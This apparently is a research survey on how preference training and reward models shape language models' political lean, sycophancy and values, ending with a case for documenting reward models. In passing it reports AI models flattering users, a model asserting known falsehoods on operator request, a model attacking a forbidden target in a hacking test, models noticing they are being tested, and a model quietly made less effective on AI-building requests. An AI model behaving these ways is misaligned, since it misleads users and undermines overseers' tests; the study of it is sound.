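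The team tested values of k from −3 to 3 and two extreme settings that put political arguments ahead of everything else. For each setting, they selected answers to 1,000 political questions and 1,000 harmful requests, added 500 ordinary examples, and fine-tuned the language model on the combined data.

### The political test and its results

The political questions came from a set of 2,000 that an OpenAI model wrote on 25 topics, with roughly equal numbers of left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral wordings. Most are requests for the model's opinion on an issue such as stricter gun control. Seven of the topics, including abortion, guns, climate and religion, never appeared in training. The team tested each trained model on 200 new questions from the training topics and 200 from the other seven.

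Another OpenAI model then rated each answer, without the question, on whether liberal or conservative Americans would like it more. The scale runs from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative), with 0 for an answer that favours neither side.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising k | More conservative | More conservative | More conservative |
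| Same effect on the seven unseen topics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Range covered, compared with existing models | Reached or passed both ends | Reached or passed both ends | Comparable |
| Instruction following, compared with the untrained model | Generally higher | Generally lower | Generally lower |

Gaebler and colleagues show the sizes of these shifts as curves and give no numbers in the text. They name only Gemma and Qwen as reaching or passing both ends of the range of existing models, which suggests that GPT-OSS fell short of at least one end.

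This is strong evidence that a reward can change a language model's political answers, because only the reward used to select the training answers changed. But the design also made a large shift easier. Repeated samples from one model are often similar, so the team instructed the models to write weaker or stronger arguments for each side. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy has to produce different answers without such instructions. If nearly all of its answers are balanced, a political weight in the reward has few one-sided answers to reinforce.

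Each setting also had only one training run. One AI model judged all the answers, and its neutral point may be wrong. The comparison between settings is more reliable, because the same error would probably affect them all.

Changing the political weights had little effect on the models' willingness to help with harmful requests. But rewarding helpfulness more strongly made some models more liberal, mainly versions of Gemma that the team had trained to be very conservative. Scores for general knowledge changed little. Instruction following improved in some models and worsened in others, but did not depend much on the political setting.

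### Helpfulness, sycophancy and gender in the same study

The other three parts of the study also show how a reward can affect behaviour its wording doesn't mention. In the helpfulness experiment, the team raised the weights on four items, including one for treating the user as an intelligent adult and one for care about the user's situation, and left every item about harm unchanged. The trained models became more helpful but also gave more help with harmful requests, including kinds that had not appeared in training.

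Sycophancy had to be graded differently because praise may be deserved. The grader compared the model's answer with a new answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The original answer counted as sycophantic if its verdict was closer to what the user wanted to hear. The team penalised sycophancy and, under a second item, disagreeing with the user just to appear independent.

The starting weights differed between the three language models. Gemma's weight rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution it had used to rank the answers discourages sycophancy. Qwen's weight was close to zero, and GPT-OSS's weight penalised sycophancy. The same written principles produced different rewards depending on which model applied them. The rubric allowed the team to see the problem in Gemma's weights and correct it before training.

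In the gender experiment, the ordinary reward models had passed on the bias planted in job recommendations, but the rubric reward passed on very little of it, even when every training label favoured the stereotype. The rubric's item on discrimination measures whether a model treats similar people differently, but not which gender benefits, so the reward had no direct way to learn a preference for the stereotype. The comparison was not quite equal, because the ordinary reward models trained on 400 job comparisons, while the rubric reward trained on 200, plus rankings from the other experiments.

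### The argument that alignment leads to the left

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a language model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Training for harmlessness discourages hate speech, discrimination and exclusion. Hagendorff links these aims to harm avoidance and fairness, the moral concerns that liberals emphasise most. Conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines mostly leave out.

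Hagendorff's argument about honesty is that an honest model follows the best evidence. Some false beliefs, such as climate change denial, are more common on the far right, so correcting them can look like political bias. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues' results in support and concludes that researchers who treat the left lean as a fault are in effect arguing against alignment. The paper also criticises efforts such as Meta's. Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of contested issues.

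Hagendorff's argument explains how a developer could produce a left-leaning model without intending to, but it is weaker as a claim that this must happen. Hagendorff accepts that a different kind of alignment could emphasise community, authority and sacredness, so the lean depends on which values the developer includes. Harm avoidance also doesn't settle most political disputes. People on both sides of the abortion debate, for example, say they want to prevent harm but disagree about who is being harmed.

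Fulay and colleagues' results also fit the honesty argument less well than Hagendorff suggests. If the left lean reflected scientific evidence, the reward models trained for truthfulness should lean furthest left on subjects such as climate change. Their gap on climate change was only 0.07, compared with 0.23 on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values. They also leaned right on the death penalty. Even on climate change, the evidence that people are causing warming is compatible with support for either a high or a low carbon tax.

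The training results of Gaebler and colleagues are even harder to reconcile with a necessary link. Their models moved far in either political direction with little change in harmfulness or general knowledge. This doesn't refute all of Hagendorff's argument, because their measure of harm covered help with harmful requests, while Hagendorff is also concerned with how a model talks about disadvantaged groups. They also did not test whether the more conservative models made more false claims about politically charged facts.

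The lean may also come from pretraining text. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that news, academic writing and social media tend to be liberal, particularly in English, and also reflect expert opinion. It found that models leaned left most strongly in English, while answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian could be more centrist or right-leaning. Larger models also tended to lean further left, perhaps because they absorb more of the patterns in their training text. Hagendorff instead attributes the lean to post-training. Researchers separately dispute how much that stage changes a model's opinions.

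### How the test affects the measured lean

Many of the studies behind this debate use political quizzes that make a model agree or disagree with a statement. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that the left lean may come from this format, because it leaves no room for a balanced answer. Tam had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complete 84 sentences, such as one about what abortion access in America should be. The model described several viewpoints instead of taking a side. The version with only pretraining often took a side, sometimes the left and sometimes the right.

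Tam also scored the model's internal activity with a measure that could distinguish tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. After instruction and preference training, the scores for the 84 prompts varied less than a third as much as before. Almost all were slightly on the Republican side, although the written answers were balanced. The model could therefore count as slightly right-leaning by its internal activity and neutral by its answers, whereas quizzes usually place language models on the left. Tam studied one small model, so larger ones may behave differently when they are free to give a balanced answer.

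Quiz results also depend on details that should not matter, such as the exact wording of a question and the order of the options, according to earlier findings described in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026). Hagendorff concedes that much of this research has poor methods, but argues that models probably do lean left, because so many studies find this.

A model's answers may also depend on who the prompt suggests is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six leading models on survey questions that divide Americans by party. One political cue about the asker changed the distance between the models' answers and those of Democrats by 0.47, while the opposite cue changed it by only 0.07 in the other direction. Descriptions with no political content, such as a retiree filling in a postal survey, had smaller effects than either cue.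 A score on such a test therefore partly measures sycophancy. The paper still treats the left lean as real, because models score strongly left on the Political Compass Test even though its statements are not balanced between left and right.

Researchers have developed tests that avoid some of these problems. IssueBench, which *Templated or fully synthetic?* builds on, combines wordings from real chat logs into millions of writing requests and rates the full answers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses thousands of real motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. It includes every motion from a given period, whereas shorter quizzes rely on experts to choose the questions. The test used by Gaebler and colleagues allows balanced answers but covers only American politics.

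The same problem affects reward model scores. Fulay and colleagues compared left-leaning statements with right-leaning ones but included no balanced alternative, which a reward model might score above both. Suppose a policy gives balanced answers 60% of the time, left-leaning answers 20% and right-leaning answers 20%, and a reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0 respectively. With β at 1, the formula for the trained policy gives 86% balanced answers, 10% left-leaning and 4% right-leaning.

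This policy would look more neutral than before on open questions, because 14% of its answers are one-sided, down from 40%. But in a test that counted only one-sided answers, the left-leaning share would have risen from 50% to 73%. Adding a balanced statement to each of the 13,855 pairs would show whether real reward models behave this way.

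## Studies in which preference training changed values little

Several research teams have tracked a model's values through training and found that preference training changed them little. Supervised fine-tuning or the choice of base model mattered more in their results. If this holds in general, developers should worry less about the reward model and more about the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

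There are good reasons to expect preference training to change values little. A pretrained model can continue text in many voices, and SFT narrows these to one main way of answering. Preference training can't add a view the policy never expresses, and the KL penalty discourages large changes. The two answers in a typical comparison may also differ in detail or tone while supporting the same position.

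The pattern appears in leading commercial models too. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them SFT on Gemini's usual data. To the team's surprise, these models scored similarly to the finished products on a range of safety tests. The team draws this conclusion only for Gemini.

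### Stances on 11 topics

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured opinions at many points during training, using 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The researchers averaged these estimates to get the share of each stance. Two of them checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

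The team first fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

Training on the two datasets produced different opinions. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. Alpaca left the neutral share nearly unchanged and raised support by 15 points. These results match the opinions in the data. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were made to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

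Bhatia and colleagues then ran preference training on two popular sets of comparisons: HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, and UltraFeedback, in which an AI judge rated the answers. They used PPO, with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and also DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not use the starting policy as a reference. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the shares of supporting, neutral and opposing answers after training on UltraFeedback.

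| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 / −5 / +1 | +7 / −13 / +6 | +11 / −10 / 0 |
| Immigration | +11 / −10 / 0 | +2 / −12 / +10 | +18 / −17 / −1 |
| Climate change action | +20 / −18 / −1 | +1 / −10 / +10 | +27 / −24 / −3 |

The team describes these changes as minimal and attributes their small size to the comparison data. In most pairs from both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style, tone or length. A reward model trained on such pairs is unlikely to learn a preference for one stance.

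### Whether a 20-point shift is small

The word "minimal" describes PPO's effect on abortion better than its effect on climate change. The 20-point shift on climate change means that about one answer in five went from neutral to supportive. This is larger than the 15-point rise in support for immigration after SFT on Alpaca, which the paper gives as an example of SFT setting a model's values.

The direction of the change also depended on the algorithm. On climate change, all three algorithms made neutral answers less common, but PPO and SimPO replaced them with supportive answers, while DPO replaced them mostly with opposing ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, training on the same comparisons changed the policy's opinions from what they were after SFT.

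A reward model may not be neutral even if most chosen and rejected answers are similar. A few unusual pairs could create a reward gap between stances, as they did for bold text in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, or the gap could come from the base model. An average over the dataset would not reveal either cause.

### Training on pairs that disagree

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two answers to each prompt clearly disagreed. For each of 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one answer that supported the topic and one that opposed it. The team trained policies with the supporting answers labeled as chosen, then repeated the training with the labels reversed. For PPO, this meant comparing two reward models trained on the same answers with opposite labels.

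The table gives the change in the share of answers taking the chosen side, in percentage points, averaged over the 11 topics.

| Starting policy | Chosen side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B after WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
| | Oppose | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| After Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
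| | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

The paper reports the same changes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, presumably by mistake, so the last two rows may apply to only one of the two models.

DPO could override the effects of SFT. On abortion, it raised the WildChat-trained Llama model's support by 84 points with one set of labels and its opposition by 90 points with the other. Preference training can therefore change opinions greatly when the comparisons are about opinions.

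Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO, the only one of the three methods with a separate reward model, largely preserves the values learned in SFT. This is true of the policies trained on WildChat, but after training on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by 36 points, more than DPO did. Two copies of the same policy, trained with reward models that had opposite labels, ended up about 36 points apart in how often they supported the topic, which is a large effect. This comparison is the closest any study in this group comes to changing only the reward model.

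The team attributes PPO's small effect after WildChat to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the paper lists the same settings for the Alpaca runs. The penalty's weight of 0.05 means a β of 20, at which the exact solution would turn even a modest reward gap into an almost complete change of stance. If the reward models had learned such a gap, the WildChat runs stopped far short of that solution.

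PPO likely changed values little in some cases because it can reinforce only answers the policy writes. The sizes of the shifts imply that, before preference training, the Llama policy trained on WildChat opposed abortion in at most 9% of its answers, since at least 86% were neutral and at least 5% supportive. The policy trained on Alpaca opposed abortion in at least 17% of its answers. When the chosen answers opposed abortion, PPO raised opposition by one point in the WildChat policy and by 35 points in the Alpaca policy. DPO depends less on what the policy writes, because the dataset supplies the opposing answers.

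Differences in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also complicate the comparison between algorithms. The rate was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO, which may explain some of DPO's apparent effect on values.

### Honesty and kindness in eight training runs

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how models balance honesty against kindness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake and asks another person, the speaker, how it tasted. The model is given the speaker's rating of the cake, out of five stars, and chooses what the speaker should say from eight options. People who want to be both honest and kind often pick an indirect phrase for a bad cake, such as "not amazing".

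The researchers interpreted the choices with a model of politeness from psychology, which gives each option a utility:

utility = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Information measures how well the listener can work out the speaker's real opinion. Kindness measures how good the listener will think that opinion is. Impression measures how well the phrase makes the speaker seem to balance these two aims in a particular way. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α × utility), where α measures how consistently the speaker picks the option with the highest utility. The team estimated the weights that best explained each language model's choices.

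The study trained policies with all eight combinations of two base models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). Each policy first went through supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from its dataset.

The choice of base model had the most lasting effect. Qwen put more weight on information and less on impression than Llama did, with both datasets and both algorithms. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training, and the two base models did not converge afterwards. The KL penalty was only a fiftieth as strong as in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, so it is unlikely to have kept the policies close to their starting points.

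The dataset also had an effect. Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and less on kindness than training on HH-RLHF did, most clearly with DPO. Murthy and colleagues say only that the base model "may have an outsized impact", and they base this on the shape of the training curves rather than a statistical comparison of the three factors.

All four PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so the experiment provides little evidence about the choice of reward model. ArmoRM's developers had trained it on parts of both datasets. Switching datasets in PPO therefore changed the prompts and the preceding SFT but not the reward model, which may be why the effect on kindness was weaker than with DPO.

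The shared reward model may have influenced one result. Murthy and colleagues also estimated the balance that a speaker tries to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. After DPO, Qwen was close to 1 and Llama noticeably lower. After PPO, all four policies were at about 0.7, despite their different base models and datasets. PPO itself could instead be the cause, and repeating the runs with a second reward model would help to distinguish the two explanations.

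Both "base models" in this experiment were instruction-following versions that Alibaba and Meta had already put through preference training. The lasting difference between them could therefore come from pretraining, SFT or the companies' own reward models. Reward models can also inherit values from the language models they start from, which could explain part of the difference, but this experiment doesn't test that.

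### Sycophancy at each stage of training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three models whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. One test measures whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Another measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third presents personal problems and loaded statements, and measures whether the model comforts the user, avoids direct advice or accepts a doubtful premise.

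| Sycophancy (%) | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
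| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the model's sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. SFT accounts for nearly all of the rise in social sycophancy over the pretrained model.

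The 92% figure makes the later changes look smaller than they are, because even the pretrained models scored well above zero. On the opinion test, it makes more sense to count from the neutral point of 50%. OLMo 3 sided with the user in 79.6% of answers after SFT and 93.5% at the end, so 13.9 of its final 43.5 points above neutral, about a third, came after SFT.

Most of that increase came after DPO, in a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Agreement with the user's opinions rose by 11.7 points in this stage, compared with 8 points in SFT. On political opinions alone, agreement rose from 75% to 93%. It is unclear how these rewards would encourage agreement. Yang and colleagues also examined the training data for sycophancy, but they left out this stage because the developers released only its prompts and rewards, not any answers.

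Averages also hide some large changes during preference training, which made some kinds of sycophancy much less common and others more common. The researchers showed the models posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. DPO raised the rate at which OLMo 3 avoided direct advice by 18 points and lowered the rate at which it accepted the writer's framing by 17 points. When SmolLM3 had to give a one-word verdict, it sided with the writer in 82% of cases after SFT and 54% after preference training. The increase in answers without a usable verdict can explain only a small part of that drop.

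Yang and colleagues looked for the source of the sycophancy by finding a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing, then measuring how strongly the training data activated it. SFT data and preference data activated the direction to a broadly similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four datasets that activated it most strongly in each model were all SFT datasets.

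This part of the evidence is weaker than the behavioural tests. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring dataset consists of maths word problems about invented people. Such problems can hardly teach flattery, so the measure may partly reflect cheerful wording and named characters, which the researchers noticed in high-scoring data. The number of examples also doesn't show how much each stage changes the model, because preference training contrasts a better answer with a worse one. In all three projects, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones, so the comparisons favoured sycophancy to some extent.

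The study shows how sycophancy changed in three projects, but it can't show what a different reward model would have done. SmolLM3's preference training used a method related to DPO, and the other two models used DPO, so all three learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Nobody trained the same SFT checkpoint with two reward models and compared the results.

### Where the example answers came from

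If SFT sets most of a model's values, those values depend on who wrote the answers it copies. In these studies, language models wrote many of them. WildChat includes answers from GPT-3.5, and Alpaca includes answers from text-davinci-003. OpenAI had already trained both models on human feedback. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% contained something like a refusal, while 38% discussed several sides. Much of the neutrality that Llama and Qwen learned in SFT therefore came from answers in which GPT-3.5 declined to comment.

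OpenAI's preference training may have created that habit, and experiments such as those of Mu and colleagues show that a reward model can make a policy refuse too much. But GPT-3.5 could also have learned it from its own SFT. Telling which happened would require comparing GPT-3.5's checkpoints from before and after preference training.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. Much of the SFT data they studied came from leading models that had already gone through preference training. For example, the SFT data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 include WildChat, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT, and the names of several SmolLM3 datasets indicate that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B generated the answers.

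Yang and colleagues found that people's answers to open-ended requests for advice comforted the user 19% of the time, and pretrained models' answers did so 22% to 30% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the rate was 65% to 84%. The models are unlikely to have learned to comfort users this often from examples that resembled the human answers. Yang and colleagues also applied their internal measure to human-written Reddit replies, which scored lower than both the SFT data and the preference data. Part of that difference may be due to style.

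The Reddit data also provide some evidence against blaming human preferences for sycophancy. Users preferred the more sycophantic reply in only 52% to 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. Training a reward model on those votes would have done little to make it favour sycophancy, though votes on a public forum may differ from the ratings that AI companies collect.

AI judges can influence the preference stage in a similar way. Bhatia and colleagues note that developers often build preference datasets from AI-written answers and score those answers with an existing reward model. In one of the four groups of comparisons in OLMo 3's preference data, a language model judged the pairs, and DPO could then pass that model's preferences on to the policy.

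The tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins shows how this could mislead a study of training stages. The habit began with a reward used to train an earlier model, and answers that mentioned goblins then entered the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Researchers comparing GPT-5.5's checkpoints might therefore have concluded that the habit came from SFT.

Such traits can also be hard to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that deleting model-written examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. A model that picks up a habit from another company's reward model may therefore keep some of it even after its developer filters out the obvious examples.

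### When a reward model can still change a value

These results are compatible with the experiments in which changing the reward clearly changed the policy. Length varies in almost every set of answers, so if the reward model prefers long answers, PPO and GRPO can reinforce them from the first step. But a policy that nearly always stays neutral on abortion produces few answers that take a side, so PPO and GRPO have few such answers to reinforce.

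The reward gaps may also differ. Ordinary comparisons may produce almost no gap on immigration, while a reward based on users' reactions may produce a large one on flattery. If OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is right, such a reward made an existing product noticeably more sycophantic.

The effects of SFT and reward models are also hard to separate fully, because a reward can act through SFT. In the political experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, a reward selected the SFT data. Someone who saw only the checkpoints before and after SFT would have correctly concluded that SFT changed the models' politics, but would have missed the reward's role.

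An experiment could separate the effect of the reward model used to select fine-tuning examples from the effect of the one used in PPO. Researchers would take two reward models with equal benchmark accuracy and use each to select example answers from the same pool. They would fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on each selection, then train two versions of each fine-tuned copy with PPO, one with each reward model. Comparing the four final policies would show how much each use of the reward model contributed to their differences.

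## Whether developers should document their choice of reward model

Outsiders can't separate the effect of a reward model from that of supervised fine-tuning unless they know which reward model the developer used, and for the leading commercial models they usually don't. The companies publish long reports on how a finished model performs in tests, and often a statement of how it should behave, but very little about what its training rewarded.

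### What developers publish now

The main public document for a commercial model is the system card, a report on its abilities and risks that the developer releases with it. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but does not describe the rewards. OpenAI credits the model's better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning" without explaining them. The card does disclose that training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions, and that OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant reward acted directly on the model's written reasoning.

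OpenAI describes its tests much more precisely than its training rewards. On HealthBench Professional, a set of medical questions, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because long answers can score higher without being more useful. In the sections on training and alignment, OpenAI doesn't mention whether the rewards treat length similarly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages, but its overview of training takes up less than one. After pretraining, Anthropic trained the model to behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution. The company also pays crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. The overview doesn't name a reward model or explain how preferences became rewards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful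 differences in the same section of the next card, from November.

OpenAI used to publish more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) describes what the company disclosed in 2022 about InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors compared the answers. Among those who filled in a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. OpenAI also released the contractors' instructions, so readers could look up the judgements in them and disagree. For example, the instructions classed a sentence about the most common kind of home-made bomb as highly harmful and a sentence defending Stalin as potentially harmful.

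Proposals for better documentation often overlook the reward too. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed the documents for five leading models, including Google's Gemini 3, and drew up a 100-point scoring scheme based on EU requirements and an index from Stanford. Safety tests and critical risks account for 45 points, and reporting on refusals and sycophancy accounts for three. No item covers the reward, so a developer could get full marks without naming its reward model. The team also read 100 model cards, the shorter descriptions published with models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, but only about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially.

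Developers who publish their recipes disclose far more about their rewards. NVIDIA named the base model behind one of its reward models, Alibaba published its reward weights, and the developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 released their preference data. But developers give mostly technical reasons for their choices. NVIDIA, for example, did not justify its generative reward model by the kinds of answer the model scores highly.

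Commercial developers may be getting less open overall. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Mamirov and colleagues drew on, has scored developers on 100 indicators since 2023. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. The 2025 edition changed some of the indicators and added companies, which may explain part of the drop.

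### Intended behaviour and actual rewards

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that set out how the companies want their models to behave. They contain some of the information that a record of the reward would, such as what the company thinks a model should refuse. OpenAI writes that it teaches its models to understand the Model Spec by working through many examples of how its principles apply.

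But the reward may not match the aim that a specification describes. In the experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution behind them discourages it, so anyone who had read only the constitution would have expected the opposite.

Priorities can also change during a project. According to González Barman and colleagues, OpenAI first told the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. By the final evaluations, it had told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A document that listed only the final priorities would have misdescribed what the reward model learned from the earlier comparisons.

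Documenting the reward model matters most when a model's behaviour changes. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models. When an operator instructs it to assert something it knows to be false, it more often complies if it judges the harm to be low. Readers can't tell from the constitution alone whether the reward, the data or something else caused this.

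### What EU and US rules ask for

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to document the reward. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI must include the key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A full answer would have to cover the reward model, but the annex doesn't mention reward models. A developer might reply only that the model was trained to predict text and then to match human preferences, which is true of most chatbots.

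The public doesn't see this documentation. Providers give it to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities on request, and the authorities must protect trade secrets. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for the documentation that marks who receives each answer. The Act entitles companies that build products on a model to a shorter list of information, which leaves out what the model is optimised for. Open-source models are exempt from both requirements unless they pose a systemic risk.

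OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of training data and applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. The same summary would still apply if OpenAI changed the reward for one of those releases.

In the United States, the relevant rules apply to language models that the federal government buys. An executive order of July 2025 set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for these models, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and officials should avoid demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data where possible. The White House budget office issued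 guidance for agencies in December 2025.

The word "intentionally" limits how far this rule applies to reward models. Probably nobody intended the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found in public reward models. The rule may also discourage measurement, because a vendor that measures a lean and then uses the reward model anyway could appear to have chosen it.

Public buyers elsewhere also have little information to guide their choice. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) observe that German authorities often choose a language model because of media coverage or its country of origin. Their benchmark for the German public sector, *MÖVE*, compares 39 models and includes scores for the provider's transparency and for political values. Country of origin is a poor guide to what a model learned to favour, since a company can build its reward model on a base model from another country, as NVIDIA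 did with a Chinese one.

### Reasons to keep a record

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that a reward model involves a value judgement, even if its developer thinks it only learns what people prefer. When raters disagree, pooling their comparisons produces one score that depends on who rated which answers and on how the training combines their votes, rather than recovering a neutral human preference.

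Suppose 40% of raters choose answers with a safety warning 95% of the time, while the other 60% choose them 15% of the time. If the developer pools the votes, answers with a warning win 47% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model scores them 0.12 points lower than answers without one. If the developer fits a separate score for each group and averages the two by group size, answers with a warning score 0.14 points higher. The same votes can therefore produce a reward model that discourages warnings or one that encourages them. According to the survey, DPO has the same problem, so a developer that trains directly on preference data has also made this kind of choice.

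Benchmark accuracy doesn't reveal such choices, and the differences can be large. Visitors to the ranking website EloEverything placed "Black people" around 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested placed it about 6,600th on average. The website's users are not a representative sample, and a bare phrase is an unusual response for a reward model to score, so this doesn't show how a trained policy would treat anyone. But a developer choosing among those ten models would surely want to know about this gap.

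The choice of reward model also affects people who had no part in it. A company that fine-tunes its model on answers from another developer's model may inherit habits from a reward it has never seen. Without the training records, it could not trace those habits as OpenAI traced the goblins. Christian and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with public reward models, whose poor documentation made it hard to attribute what they observed to particular design choices.

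Readers also need to know what a developer rewarded to interpret its tests. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier, forbidden way to get the answer. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This result would mean much less if OpenAI had rewarded Astra for avoiding that trap. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI clarified that it had not built training environments to target this test, although it had penalised cheating on other tasks.

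Disclosure can also let outsiders object to a developer's choices. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic initially made Claude Fable 5 less effective, without notifying the user, on requests related to building highly capable AI. The system card disclosed this limit, and Anthropic has since modified it.

### Objections and replies

Preference training changed a model's values little in some studies, but other experiments found clear effects, and a developer can't know beforehand which result to expect. Critics of a documentation requirement can point to the first group of studies and object that a page about the reward model directs attention to the wrong place if supervised fine-tuning or the base model matters more. This objection is a better reason to also record where the fine-tuning answers came from than to leave out the reward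 model.

A buyer may also learn more from tests of the finished model. If a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot flatters patients, a reward gap is only indirect evidence. Where a good test of the finished model exists, it should count for more than anything measured on the reward model. But developers test only for problems they have thought of, and the tests OpenAI used to approve the GPT-4o update did not include one for sycophancy.

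Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI reported that, at maximum effort, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given the high level of test awareness and the short time for testing. A record of the reward used in training can't replace such tests, but it doesn't depend on how the model behaves during them.

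Rewards also change during training, so a record can be out of date before the model is released. Smith and colleagues note that static documents capture one moment in a system that keeps changing, and Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely update documentation when a model changes. Dated versions would help and are feasible. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has six dated changes from its first month. Since the GPT-4o rollback, the company has also promised to announce even subtle updates to its models.

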